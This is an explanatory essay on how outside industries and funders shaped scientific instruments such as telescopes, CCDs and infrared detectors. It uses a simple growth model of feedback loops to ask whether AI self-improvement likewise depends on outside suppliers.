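# How outside industries drove the progress of scientific instruments, and whether AI self-improvement depends on outsiders in the same way

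## The claim, and what makes a feedback loop open or closed

Scientific instruments, such as telescopes, microscopes, spectrographs and particle detectors, detect and measure things that the unaided senses miss. They help to produce science, and science helps to produce better instruments, since what physicists learn about light and matter can go into the design of the next lens or detector. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

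Scientists have never run this loop on their own products alone. Glassmakers, chipmakers, telephone companies and armed forces developed many of the parts that made instruments better, and they did so for customers with no interest in stars or cells. A part of this kind is an imported technology, meaning a component, material or method that somebody first developed for customers outside the science that later uses it. A feedback loop that needs inputs it does not produce is *open*. A *closed* loop produces every input that limits its progress. (Control engineers use "open loop" for a system without any feedback, which is a different idea.)

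The distinction has started to matter for artificial intelligence. AI systems now speed up some of the research that goes into their successors, but the chips, the electricity and much of the data come from other industries. If this loop is open, its suppliers may limit how fast it can go, though an open loop can still accelerate under some conditions. Scientific instruments are a good case for studying those conditions because their record covers four centuries.

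### Where the claim comes from

Martin Harwit, an astrophysicist at Cornell University, made the fullest case for outside influence on an observational science. For *Cosmic Discovery* (1981, reissued in 2019), he listed 43 phenomena, from stars and planets to gamma-ray bursts, and traced how people had found each of them. He saw seven trends in these histories, three of which support the case for outside influence, and he also described the trends in a 1981 magazine article for physicists, *Physicists and astronomy*.

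Discoveries of new phenomena quickly follow new techniques. The large majority of the discoveries astronomers made between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of the technique they depended on being introduced into astronomy. None came from an instrument more than 25 years old. Harwit adds that a novel instrument soon exhausts its capacity for discovery. It stays useful for routine analysis, but finding new kinds of object with it again usually requires raising its sensitivity or resolving power by orders of magnitude.

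Many of the discoverers had trained outside astronomy. Even before 1954, outsiders made half of the discoveries on the list. After the Second World War, physicists made two-thirds of the major discoveries, although they made up less than a third of the astronomical workforce.

Much of the equipment had a military origin. James Stanley Hey, a troubleshooter for the British radar network, led the group that detected a fluctuating radio signal whose source turned out to be far beyond our galaxy. Infrared astronomers benefited from military research on sensitive detectors. Gamma-ray bursts turned up in data from the Vela satellites, which the US military had designed to detect secret nuclear explosions.

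These trends prove less about imported components than they first seem to. The trend about training concerns people. A physicist who builds an X-ray telescope is an outsider to astronomy, but it does not follow that any industry developed the telescope's parts for somebody else. Another of Harwit's trends points the other way, because observers often built the discovering instrument themselves and kept sole control of it, as Antony Hewish and Jocelyn Bell did when they found pulsars. On military equipment, Harwit writes "many" and gives examples but no count. Seventeen of his 43 discoveries also date from an unusual period, 1946 to 1974, when armies had just paid for a great deal of radio and rocket hardware. In a review of the book, the engineer Whitham Reeve notes that the new equipment at first came from surplus wartime systems and that purpose-built equipment came later.

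In *The Exploration of the Unknown*, the radio astronomers Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues listed 17 key discoveries in their field at metre and centimetre wavelengths and found that 11 were not a direct result of theory. They agree with Harwit that new technology is important, and they repeat his observation that it often comes from outside the field, frequently from the military. But Harwit had concluded, mainly about optical telescopes, that size had little effect on who made the discoveries, whereas they found that the largest radio telescopes of the time dominated. This is a problem for a strong version of the import claim, because a bigger dish is largely more of a technology that astronomers already have.

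Harwit later went further. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Martin Harwit* (2014), he said that astronomy "imports most of its theoretical and observational tools from elsewhere", naming physics, industry and the military. He explained that society limits its spending on astronomy because the field yields few immediate benefits, so astronomers take up tools that others designed for practical problems.

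A second list comes from an instrument builder, Appenzeller (2016). *Astronomical technology* looks back over fifty years of work in the field and names six important technologies that astronomers adopted from elsewhere: the telescope itself, photography, photomultipliers (vacuum tubes that turn a single particle of light into a measurable pulse of charge), computers, CCDs (silicon chips that collect light) and adaptive optics, which corrects the blurring of the atmosphere while the telescope observes. Most of a modern observatory depends on these technologies.

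But adoption is only one of four sources of progress that Appenzeller names. The others are the steady improvement of existing technologies, forceful individuals who could get big projects funded, and teams who enjoyed technical problems. He also says that much of the past progress rested on gradual work. One of his examples is a polarimeter, an instrument that measures the orientation of light waves, which he built at Yerkes Observatory near Chicago in the 1960s. Astronomers had tried to count single photons with photomultipliers in the 1950s but gave up because the counts stopped being proportional to the light. Appenzeller designed a circuit that fixed this, and statistical errors fell by a factor of two to three. A small custom-built controller then cut the observing time for each object by a factor of five to ten, so a week's programme fitted into one night. These gains came from an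 astronomer's work with two imported technologies, the photomultiplier and the computer.

Harwit and Appenzeller seem to disagree about the 1960s. Harwit sees the decade as a showcase of new techniques, while Appenzeller calls its technical advances small and remarks that most of its discoveries relied on conventional technology: photographic plates, old-fashioned Geiger counters, and an antenna from an earlier communications project. They disagree mostly about what "new" means. Harwit dates a technique from its introduction into astronomy, so a Geiger counter used to observe X-ray stars counts as new even though laboratories had long used it. On this reading the import claim still holds fairly well, since a technology can be revolutionary for one field long after it has become routine for its original users.

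### Who invented it, who paid, and who made it work

"Driven from outside" is ambiguous because it can refer to who invented a component, who paid for its development, or who made it fit for science. The answers can differ widely for a single instrument, as a few of Harwit's own cases show.

The spectroscope splits light into its colours, and the pattern shows which chemical elements are present. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out the method in the laboratory around 1860. William Huggins, a young Englishman of independent means, then persuaded his neighbour, the chemist W. Allen Miller, to help him apply it to the stars, and they devised a spectroscope for the telescope in Huggins's private observatory. In 1864 Huggins pointed it at a nebula in the constellation Draco and saw a few bright lines, which indicated glowing gas. A swarm of stars would have produced a continuous band.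 The invention came to astronomy from elsewhere in science, and no outside industry played a large part.

The discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, looks quite different. Bell Telephone Laboratories owned the horn-shaped antenna and had used it for communications. In 1961 E. A. Ohm, an engineer there, measured about two degrees more noise than he could explain. A second system showed a similar excess two years later. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson then studied the antenna until they were sure of every known source of noise, and in 1965 they reported that an excess of roughly 3 kelvin remained in every direction and season. The telephone company supplied the hardware and the money, but the scientists turned the antenna into a scientific instrument by calibrating it.

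With the Vela satellites, the military did practically everything, including making the discovery. Scientists invented the first X-ray telescopes, but one of the pioneering groups worked inside a military institution, the US Naval Research Laboratory.

Sciences probably depend on outsiders most for payment. Ideas are easy to borrow. Huggins could read about Kirchhoff's method and get a working instrument with a neighbour's help, but nobody could have built a radar network that way. When a component needs years of costly development before it works, a science with a small budget has to wait for a richer customer to pay for it. Outsiders have little reason to adapt the component for scientific use, so that work tends to fall to scientists. A count of "outside" contributions will therefore be high or low depending on which kind it counts.

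### A model of an instrument that helps to improve itself

A little algebra makes the claim precise. Let $I$ stand for the capability of an instrument, such as a telescope's sensitivity to faint sources, and let $T$ stand for the level of the outside technology it draws on. Suppose that capability improves at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a\,T^{\beta} I^{\phi}$$

The left side is the improvement per year. The constant $a$ covers what stays the same on the scientists' side, such as their number and their skill at adapting things. The two exponents are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If outside technology gets one percent better, yearly improvement rises by $\beta$ percent. If the instrument itself gets one percent better, yearly improvement changes by $\phi$ percent.

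$\phi$ alone determines the feedback loop. When $\phi$ is positive, good instruments make the next improvement easier. When it is negative, the easy improvements have already been made and each step is harder than the last. When it is zero, there is no loop, and the instrument improves only through what outsiders and scientists put in.

The equation adapts a model from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, revised an earlier theory in which a fixed research effort could keep an economy growing for ever, because its predictions did not match the record of industrial countries. In his version growth still comes out of research, but its long-run rate depends on quantities that economists usually take as given from outside. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the production of new ideas as $R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$, where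 $R$ is the number of researchers, $A$ is the stock of ideas and $\phi$ is below 1. In the instrument model outside technology takes the place of the researchers. (Jones also uses the letter $\beta$, but for the quantity $1-\phi$.)

Now let outside technology grow at a steady rate $g$. Dividing the equation by $I$ gives the instrument's growth rate:

$$g_I = a\,T^{\beta} I^{\phi-1}$$

For $g_I$ to stay constant, the right side must stay constant as well. The factor $T^{\beta}$ rises at the rate $\beta g$. With $\phi$ below 1, the factor $I^{\phi-1}$ falls at the rate $(1-\phi)g_I$. The two movements cancel when

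$$g_I = \frac{\beta g}{1-\phi}$$

The path is also stable. If an instrument improves faster than this, it gets ahead of its imports and the falling factor slows it down, while an instrument that improves more slowly catches up.

If outside technology grows at 10 percent a year and $\beta = 0.5$, the instrument improves by 5 percent a year without a loop ($\phi = 0$) and by 10 percent a year with a loop of moderate strength ($\phi = 0.5$). The loop doubles the effect of growth in outside technology, but if that growth stops ($g = 0$), the instrument's steady growth is zero in both cases.

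If the outside technology suddenly stops improving, the instrument keeps improving because scientists can still use the technology at its last level, but growth slows. After $t$ years, the instrument's growth rate is its starting value divided by $1 + \beta g t$, where $g$ is the rate at which the outside technology used to grow.

| | No loop ($\phi = 0$) | Loop ($\phi = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth while outside technology grows 10% a year | 5% | 10% |
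| Growth 20 years after outside technology stops improving | 2.5% | 5% |
| Total gain over those 20 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| Total gain if outside technology had kept improving | 2.7 times | 7.4 times |

The growth rate halves after 20 years in both columns. The timing is the same because $\phi$ drops out of the slowdown formula. A stronger loop (as long as $\phi$ stays below 1) gives faster initial growth, but the growth rate falls by the same fraction over the same number of years. The right-hand system improves fourfold in 20 years with no outside progress, so someone who looked only at the total gain might think it doesn't need outsiders, even though its growth is slowing.

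When $\phi$ is above 1, the factor $I^{\phi-1}$ rises as the instrument improves, so growth speeds up even with $T$ frozen. With $\phi = 1.1$ and a starting rate of 10 percent a year, growth reaches 20 percent a year after 50 years. The formula gives infinite capability after 100 years, but some physical limit would have made it useless before then. When $\phi$ is exactly 1, a frozen $T$ gives constant growth, but there is no special reason for a real system to have exactly that value.

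In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same three cases to AI. They call the case above 1 *self-sustaining acceleration*, a term that fits any technology whose growth rate rises as it improves while all outside inputs stay constant. They chose the term because people had used "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things, including any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly everything humans have ever made.

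Measurements of research productivity suggest that $\phi$ is below 1 for real technologies. Jones puts it at about −2 for the US economy as a whole, assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much, and at about 0.8 for the density of transistors on computer chips. The chip figure implies a strong feedback loop. Density grew by a stable 35 percent a year for decades, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or roughly 6 percent a year. With $\phi = 0.8$, the multiplier $1/(1-\phi)$ is 5, so 6 percent growth in research effort should produce 30 percent growth in density, close to the observed rate. If research effort had stayed flat, the doubling every two years would, in this model, have steadily slowed.

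Neither figure concerns a scientific instrument, and for instruments the usual evidence is ambiguous. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the weakest radio sources that astronomers can detect became about a million times weaker over 60 years, a steady factor of ten per decade. This curve could come from an instrument with $\phi = 0.5$ and fast-growing imports, or from one with $\phi = 1$ and imports that never improved. Because a smooth exponential fits both a loop that depends on outside progress and one that doesn't need it, telling them apart requires looking at times when the outside supply stopped, or tracking the parts one by one. Wilkinson and colleagues believed that growth would stall without a new technology, because receivers were already close to their fundamental limits. They placed their hopes in cheap mass-produced transistor circuits and digital computing, both of them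 imports. Their expectation fits a value of $\phi$ below 1, though they were arguing for a new telescope, the Square Kilometre Array, and had a reason to stress the limits of existing ones.

### Needing an input, and needing more of it

Saying that an instrument needs chips is different from saying that it needs better chips every year to keep improving at the same pace.

In the model, the instrument needs $T$ whenever $\beta$ is above zero. If $T$ falls to zero, improvement stops, whatever the value of $\phi$. A loop with $\phi = 1.1$ is therefore open by definition, yet it accelerates even when $T$ is constant, so a supplier cannot stop the acceleration merely by declining to improve its product. If the supplier withdrew half of $T$, with $\beta = 0.5$, the growth rate would drop once, by about 29 percent, and then climb again from that lower point, so the withdrawal would only delay the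 system.

Conversely, a loop can depend on no imported technology and still slow down forever, as it does when $\beta$ is zero and $\phi$ is 0.5. A science that made all its own instruments from its own discoveries could therefore still stagnate.

It also matters whether the import is knowledge or goods. Jones builds his theory on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. The code for a spreadsheet program needs inventing only once for a million workers to use it, but they also need a million computers. An astronomer who has learned how to build a spectroscope keeps that knowledge if the people who taught it vanish, but one who relies on a factory for detectors loses the supply if the factory closes. Imported knowledge therefore behaves like a constant $T$ after the supplier leaves, whereas imported goods run out or wear out.

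A second difficulty with goods is that the amount needed can grow with the system. Some bacteria can double their numbers every twenty minutes as long as they have enough nutrients, and Jones notes that at this rate a colony would match the mass of the Earth within two days. This doesn't happen because each new cell needs nutrients, and a constant supply that is ample for a small colony is too little for a large one. The supply must grow for the colony to keep growing, and no improvement in the cells removes that requirement.

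The instrument model leaves this out because it keeps the elasticities constant, so a better instrument can always make up for a fixed import. Real inputs are often complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the use of the other. Suppose an observation takes an hour of exposure and an hour for turning and re-centring the telescope, which was a nuisance with the polarimeter that Appenzeller found at Yerkes. A detector ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, but a further tenfold gain cuts it only to about 61. The elasticity of the telescope's speed with respect to the detector's speed falls from 0.5 to 0.09 and then to 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same effect in AI, where faster progress in one algorithm does little once another, slower one takes up most of the computation. They call the result a growth spurt, in which a system can meet the condition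 for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it, so a value of $\phi$ above 1 today may not last.

### The answer depends on the boundary

So far we have treated $T$ as arriving from outside. But outside technologies have feedback loops of their own, and some of their inputs may come from the science that imports them. Whether the loop is open then depends on where we draw the boundary between a system's own work and what it imports.

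Take two sectors, say an instrument science with capability $A$ and an industry with capability $B$. Each has an own-elasticity of 0.5, and each also benefits from the other:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{0.5}B^{c}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = B^{0.5}A^{d}$$

Neither sector can accelerate alone, since 0.5 is below 1. If the cross-elasticities $c$ and $d$ are both 0.6 and the two sectors start equal, they stay equal. $A$ can then replace $B$ in the first equation, which becomes $dA/dt = A^{1.1}$. Because the exponent is above 1, the two sectors accelerate together without outside help, although the growth rate of each would fall if it were alone.

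For unequal cross-elasticities the general rule comes from work on networks of research sectors. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for such networks: growth becomes faster than exponential when the combined strength of the feedback loops overcomes the diminishing returns to new ideas. In practice one arranges the elasticities in a table, with a row and a column for each sector, and calculates the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the whole network reinforces itself. The threshold is again 1. For two sectors with the same own-elasticity of 0.5, the number is

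$$0.5 + \sqrt{c \cdot d}$$

With 0.6 in both directions, it is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, as before. With 0.6 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, it is about 0.74, and the pair does not accelerate.

If $B$ rises by one percent, then by the logic of the one-sector model, $A$ rises by 0.6/(1 − 0.5), or 1.2 percent. If $A$ influences $B$ equally strongly, that increase in $A$ raises $B$ by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44 percent. This is more than the original one percent, so the effect grows with each lap of the loop. If the return influence is only 0.1, the factor on the way back is 0.2, $B$ rises by only 0.24 percent, and the effect dies out over successive laps. Strong dependence in one direction cannot make up for a weak return, because the two influences multiply.

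A statement such as "astronomy is driven from outside" has no definite meaning until we specify what counts as outside. In the first example, an observer who studied only the instrument science would measure an own-elasticity of 0.5, see a steadily improving import, and conclude that the science depends on outsiders. An observer who treated both sectors as one system would conclude from the same data that the system drives itself, and both observers would be right. Nearly every technological loop is closed if the boundary includes the whole world economy, and every loop is open if the boundary includes only a single laboratory.

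Harwit's figures also depend on where the boundary is drawn. If it is drawn around astronomy as a profession, physicists are outsiders, and they account for two-thirds of the major post-war discoveries. If it is drawn around physical science as a whole, physicists are insiders, and only the radar, the satellites and the telephone company's antenna come from outside. The narrower boundary is useful for deciding whom an observatory should hire, but the wider one is better for the question of imported technology because it separates science from the customers who paid for things other than science.

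A loop can also close through money. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the technological loop, in which research in one field makes research in another more productive, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. A company that sells the use of its AI systems can spend the revenue on more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already. Astronomers have almost no such loop, because a telescope that sees twice as far brings its owners no extra income to spend on better parts. Harwit gave this shortage of practical benefits as the reason astronomers import technology, and it leaves them looking for components that richer customers have already paid to develop.

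## Electronic light detectors from the semiconductor and defence industries

The charge-coupled device, or CCD, is the usual example of a component that richer customers paid for first. Telephone engineers invented it in 1969 as a computer memory. By 1987 every major telescope in the world had a CCD camera, according to *Sky on a Chip*, by James Janesick and Morley Blouke. Janesick developed CCDs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and Blouke worked on them for the manufacturer Tektronix. They credited detectors with letting astronomers study objects hundreds or even thousands of times fainter than in the 1930s, even though telescopes were no bigger than two generations earlier.

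The CCD's full history makes it a less clear example of an outside industry driving scientific instruments. Scientists paid for a good part of its development, and some of the people involved think that science drove it.

### How a CCD makes an image

A CCD is a slice of silicon with rows of small electrodes on its surface. A photon that enters the silicon can knock an electron loose. The voltage on a nearby electrode attracts and holds the electron, so during an exposure each pixel collects electrons in proportion to the light that falls on it.

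The chip then has to deliver those electrons without mixing those from different pixels. In the common design, each pixel has three electrodes side by side, and only the middle one holds charge during the exposure. To start the readout, the control circuit switches on the right-hand electrode, so the charge spreads under both, and then switches off the middle one, which moves all the charge to the right. Three such steps carry every packet of charge one pixel along its row. At the end of the rows, a second line of electrodes takes one packet from each row and passes them one at a time to an amplifier, which produces a voltage proportional to the charge. A converter turns the voltage into a number. Because the packets always arrive in the same order, a computer can put each number in its place in the picture.

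Jerome Kristian, an astronomer at the Carnegie Institution, compared this to measuring rainfall with buckets spread over a field. After the storm, conveyor belts carry the buckets to the edge of the field, where another belt takes them to a single measuring station.

The transfers have to be nearly perfect. If a packet loses a ten-thousandth of its charge at every pixel it crosses, only 90 percent of its electrons remain after 1,000 pixels, and those left behind smear the image. The amplifier also adds a random error to every number. Astronomers express this *readout noise* in electrons, and for faint objects it can matter as much as the share of photons that the chip records.

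### From computer memory to the telescope

Jack Morton, who ran the electronics division of the telephone company AT&T's Bell Laboratories, was keen on magnetic bubble memory, which stored data as tiny magnetised spots that moved along a film of garnet. He was considering moving resources to it from semiconductors, and he told the semiconductor group to devise a rival. In his Nobel lecture, *The Invention and Early History of the CCD*, Smith (2009) recalls that he and Willard Boyle sketched one, the charge-coupled device (CCD), on a blackboard in little more than an hour. Accounts differ on whether this was in September or October 1969. Their design used packets of charge instead of magnetic bubbles, and a row of metal-oxide-semiconductor capacitors instead of garnet. The chip industry was already developing that structure for transistors, so Bell had a working test device in less than a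 week. The European Southern Observatory's *50 years of CCDs* notes that the first CCD came out of a transistor manufacturing facility.

Smith's department was also working on a camera tube for the Picturephone, AT&T's video telephone. The tube used an electron beam to read a slice of silicon covered with diodes. The engineers badly wanted to eliminate the beam, so they saw at once that a CCD could take pictures. Boyle and Smith shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physics, though QEPrize's *George Smith* credits their colleague Michael Tompsett with the light-sensitive version.

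CCD memories never became important, and the Picturephone, the other intended use, was a commercial disaster. According to Roth (2023) in *A brief History of Image Sensors in the Optical*, AT&T spent $500 million on it over about 15 years and sold only a few systems. By then, other companies had begun developing CCDs. Fairchild Semiconductor, which one of Smith's co-workers had joined, released a chip with 100 by 100 pixels in 1973. RCA followed with a chip of 512 by 320 pixels, the resolution of a television picture.

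JPL set up a CCD programme in 1972 because it needed a camera for planetary spacecraft that was smaller and tougher than the vacuum tubes it was flying. It first tried chips from Fairchild and RCA, but *From Quarks to Quasars* (Holland, 2005) explains that both had flaws for scientific work. Fairchild's design covered part of each pixel with a light shield, which wasted photons. RCA's moved charge along the silicon surface, where defects trapped some of it. JPL therefore paid Texas Instruments to develop something better, in a programme that ran for more than ten years. By 1976 the programme had produced a chip with 400 by 400 pixels, and *A Large Imaging Array CCD Program* (Vescelus and Antcliffe, 1976) reports tests of this chip and a smaller one.

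Astronomers tried CCDs early. Nobel Prize material quoted by Roth dates the first CCD pictures of the Moon to 1974. In 1975, JPL and the University of Arizona used a CCD to photograph Uranus through a 61-inch telescope near Tucson. From 1976, JPL took a "traveling camera" around observatories to demonstrate the device, and in 1979 Kitt Peak in Arizona mounted a 320-by-512-pixel CCD camera on one of its telescopes.

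This was fast by astronomy's standards, and the CCD had the support of a space agency. Julius Elster and Hans Geitel, two German schoolteachers who did physics in their spare time, patented a sensitive photoelectric cell in 1893 and spent years trying to interest astronomers in it. The first paper in an astronomical journal that used one of their instruments appeared in 1913. Roth quotes its author, Paul Guthnick, who thought the technical difficulties had put off astronomers with no training in physics.

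In 1976 the plan for the Hubble Space Telescope's main camera still called for a vacuum tube because, according to *TV system considerations for the Space Telescope* (1976), the tube could expose for several hours with only modest cooling, whereas a CCD had to run at about −100 °C. In 1977 NASA asked JPL to build the telescope's Wide Field and Planetary Camera, which used CCDs and was JPL's first CCD flight project. In *Replacing a technology* (1985), the historians Smith and Tatarewicz note that NASA had to choose only seven years after Bell published the idea of the CCD. They attribute the fast adoption to "market pull", "invention push" and the active interest of planetary scientists. One of those scientists, James Westphal of Caltech, had worked on silicon camera tubes at Palomar Observatory in the early 1970s, and he and the astronomer James Gunn proposed the CCD camera.

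### What a CCD gained over a photographic plate

For a century, astronomers recorded most of their images of the sky on glass plates, which wasted nearly all the light. Holland puts the quantum efficiency of photographic film (the share of arriving photons it records) at 1 percent, and that of a good scientific CCD at more than 90 percent at its best wavelength.

To see what this is worth, take the 5-metre telescope at Palomar and replace a plate of 1 percent efficiency with a CCD of 80 percent. The detector now records 80 times as much light. A mirror's collecting area grows with the square of its diameter $D$, so the mirror that would bring in the same extra light for the plate has a diameter of

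$$D = 5\ \text{m}\times\sqrt{\frac{80}{1}} \approx 45\ \text{m}$$

Nobody has built an optical telescope of that size.

The example depends heavily on the efficiency assumed for the plate, and published figures vary. Janesick and Blouke give 2 or 3 percent for the most sensitive astronomical emulsions, while Smith gives 5 percent for film. The equivalent mirror shrinks to 26 metres at 3 percent and 20 metres at 5 percent. Early CCDs were also less efficient than later ones, at 50 to 70 percent in 1987. The gain in efficiency was probably between 10 and 80 times.

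In good conditions, a 45-metre mirror would produce sharper images, which a better detector cannot do. Early CCDs were also tiny. Even coarse 35-millimetre film resolved the equivalent of about 25 million pixels, roughly 150 times as many as RCA's chip, so for mapping large areas of sky, the CCD's smaller field of view cancelled its gain in efficiency.

Besides being more efficient than photographic plates, CCDs are far better for measuring brightness. A plate's response to light is complicated, and the best plates could reproduce a brightness range of only 100 to 1. A CCD's signal doubles when the light doubles, over a range of up to 100,000 to 1. Roth gives the example of 47 Tucanae, a crowded star cluster. In 1977 astronomers could measure its stars down to 19th magnitude, and ten years later, with a CCD, they could reach 24th, which is 100 times fainter. Detecting more photons can hardly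 explain all of that gain, because when the glow of the sky is the main source of noise, 80 times as much light lets an observer see only about nine times fainter. Much of the rest probably came from the CCD's regular response, which allowed programs such as Peter Stetson's DAOPHOT to separate the images of overlapping stars.

### What scientists added

The scientific improvements usually listed include thinning the chip, lighting it from behind and reducing its readout noise. Electrodes on the front of a chip absorb some of the light, especially blue light. Lighting the chip from behind avoids this loss, but the silicon must then be only about 10 micrometres thick, or electrons will diffuse into neighbouring pixels before an electrode collects them.

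Most of these ideas came from industry.

| Improvement | What it does | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Buried channel | Moves charge below the surface, away from defects | Boyle and Smith at Bell Labs |
| Thinning and back illumination | Keeps the electrodes out of the light's path | Bell's camera tube for the Picturephone; RCA's chip also had back illumination |
| Correlated double sampling | Measures the output before and after each packet arrives and subtracts, which cancels an error of the circuit | A patent of 1973 by M. H. White and colleagues |
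| Low-noise preamplifier | Adds only about 2 electrons of noise | Janesick at JPL |
| Calibration on the telescope | Corrects for differences between pixels | Observers |

JPL and Texas Instruments put the first three into one system and kept working on it until it was good enough. Gunn and Westphal (1981), in *Care, Feeding, And Use Of Charge-Coupled Device (CCD) Imagers At Palomar Observatory*, list the readout noise of each chip they had used. The first two Texas Instruments chips had 100 electrons of noise, a later one had 15, and the 800 by 800 chip for Hubble had 7.5. RCA's commercial chip had 40.

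These numbers make a large difference to a faint object. If a pixel collects $N$ electrons from the object and the readout noise is $r$, the ratio of signal to noise, ignoring light from the sky, is

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N+r^2}}$$

With 100 electrons of signal, the early Texas Instruments chip gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, which is too low to be useful. RCA's chip gives 2.4 and the Hubble chip gives 8. To reach 8 with the early chip, an observer would have to expose more than eight times as long. A decade of development for science therefore helped observations of the faintest objects nearly as much as replacing the photographic plate had, by the more cautious estimate, but it helped very little with bright objects.

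Gunn and Westphal also found that they needed both laboratory tests and telescope tests. Nobody had expected the worst remaining problems, and the subtle ones appeared only in real astronomical data. Each pixel responded slightly differently, for example, so they photographed an evenly lit spot inside the telescope dome and divided every exposure by that picture. They had to take the picture through exactly the same optics as the exposure, which is more trouble than any manufacturer of television cameras would have taken.

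### Did science drive the CCD?

Roth argues that the CCD was not ready for a broad market in the 1970s and that the needs of scientists were "the engine that has uniquely propelled the development of CCDs", with consumer products following once the device was proven in scientific use. Janesick went further in a 2023 message to Roth, writing that "it was the entire astronomical team that developed the CCD", and indirectly the CMOS sensor. Both men have a stake in this account, since Roth is an astronomer writing for detector builders and Janesick spent his career on the JPL programme. But Janesick saw the work first-hand, and the noise figures from Palomar support his account. NASA's money turned the commercial chips of the 1970s from poor scientific detectors into excellent ones.

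The claim is weaker for CCDs in general. *Scientific CCD technology at JPL*, written about twenty years after the CCD was invented, states that consumer uses, especially home video cameras, dominated manufacturing, and that scientific chips had significantly different requirements. By 1990 nearly all digital cameras used CCDs, including models from Sony, Panasonic, Toshiba and Sharp, according to PetaPixel's *The 60-Year History of Digital Image Sensors As Told By Those Involved* (2025). Sony had invested heavily in CCDs for camcorders. The Japanese companies kept the light-shielded design that JPL had rejected, and recovered some of the lost light by placing a tiny lens over each pixel. They had their own customers and solved their own problems, so they don't seem to have needed astronomers to prove the technology first.

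The role of spy satellites is less clear. Around 1970 the American government was considering a reconnaissance satellite that would send its pictures down by radio instead of returning film. Day's *Intersections in real time* describes how Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, argued for a design with a fixed mirror and a solid array of detectors. The result was the KH-11, first launched in December 1976. An archived Wikipedia article, *Charge-coupled device*, gives the first KH-11 a CCD of 800 by 800 pixels, but Encyclopedia.pub describes an array of light-sensitive diodes, with a CCD possible only in the next version. The second account fits the public record better, because the largest chip that JPL and Texas Instruments reported in 1976 had a quarter as many pixels as the one in the Wikipedia article, though a secret programme could have been ahead. The armed forces did buy silicon detectors.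 Texas Instruments had built an imaging tube for an Air Force system that flew over Vietnam, according to Image Sensors World's *Texas Instruments Documentation* (2023). But it is unclear whether military money sped up the CCD itself.

So the telephone company invented the device, and several customers paid for different versions. Roth and Janesick are right about the scientific version, but Texas Instruments could build what JPL asked for only because it already knew how to make silicon chips for other customers.

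Whether the detector came from outside astronomy also depends on what counts as astronomy. Palomar got its first Texas Instruments chip through JPL, which wanted CCDs for the Galileo mission to Jupiter as well as for Hubble. If planetary exploration is part of astronomy, scientists were developing their own detector, but for astronomers using ground-based telescopes, NASA's spacecraft programme was itself the rich outside customer.

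### Infrared detectors, with and without a military customer

Infrared astronomy allows a rough comparison that the CCD does not, because the armed forces wanted the same detectors as astronomers at shorter infrared wavelengths, but almost nobody outside astronomy wanted detectors for longer ones.

Silicon cannot detect most infrared light because the photons carry too little energy to free an electron. The longest wavelength a simple semiconductor detector can record, in micrometres, is 1.24 divided by the energy needed to free an electron, in electronvolts. Silicon needs about 1.1 electronvolts, so its limit is near 1.1 micrometres. Indium antimonide needs only 0.22 electronvolts, so its limit is 5.6 micrometres. When so little energy is needed, heat can also free electrons, so a detector for wavelengths of 5 micrometres must be cooled to roughly 40 kelvin.

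Engineers build these arrays from two chips. One is made of indium antimonide or a similar material and absorbs the light. The other is an ordinary silicon circuit that reads out the signal. A small bump of indium connects each pixel on the first chip to its own amplifier on the second.

Judith Pipher of the University of Rochester got one of the first infrared arrays through a friend. According to her account on the teaching site eCUIP, a colleague left in the late 1970s to work for a group that built detectors. She asked him to get her an array if he could, and eventually he did. It had 32 by 32 pixels, came from military work, and had "Tank Breaker" written on it. Her group pointed it at the Moon, Jupiter and Saturn, then at the galaxy M82, and she calls it the first infrared array in the world to make astronomical observations. Rieke (2023), in *Infrared detectors enable spectacular infrared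 astronomy*, calls such routes from defence companies to astronomers "eccentric".

Marcia Rieke began more conventionally, as *My NASA Experience* describes, with a NASA grant to buy a 32 by 32 array from Rockwell and test it. She found that its dark current, the false signal it produced in the absence of light, was orders of magnitude lower than Rockwell had quoted. When she phoned to ask how the company had measured it, the engineer said he had covered the window with aluminium foil. The foil kept out visible light, but at room temperature it glowed in the infrared. Rockwell did not know it had built a detector good enough for Hubble until an astronomer tested it. Her discovery led to a Hubble instrument, NICMOS, and later to the 40-megapixel near-infrared camera on the James Webb Space Telescope.

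George Rieke (2007), in *Infrared Detector Arrays for Astronomy*, measured progress by multiplying the number of pixels by the square of each pixel's sensitivity. This gives the speed at which a camera can survey the sky to a given faintness. For near-infrared detectors, that speed had doubled about every seven months for some 20 years. "Astronomers can only take a little credit", he wrote, because the military made the initial investments in the design and the manufacturing process. NASA and the National Science Foundation paid for later improvements.

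Military funding did not extend to long wavelengths. *Infrared Detectors for Astrophysics* (Richards and McCreight, 2005) puts the limit at about 40 micrometres, beyond which arrays came mainly from national laboratories and universities. *Mission Concept for the Single Aperture Far-Infrared (SAFIR) Observatory* (Benford, Amato and colleagues, 2004) attributes the gap to technical hurdles and the lack of direct uses in defence and industry, and names NASA missions as the only major customer. *Far-Infrared Instrumentation and Technology Development for the Next Decade* (Farrah, Ennico Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that there were still so few commercial uses that scientists had to build the arrays themselves.

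Some of this work was done by hand. For the Spitzer Space Telescope, launched in 2003, technicians connected germanium bars of 32 pixels each to readout chips and stacked the bars into a 32-by-32 array. The array had the same number of pixels as Pipher's military chip from about twenty years earlier.

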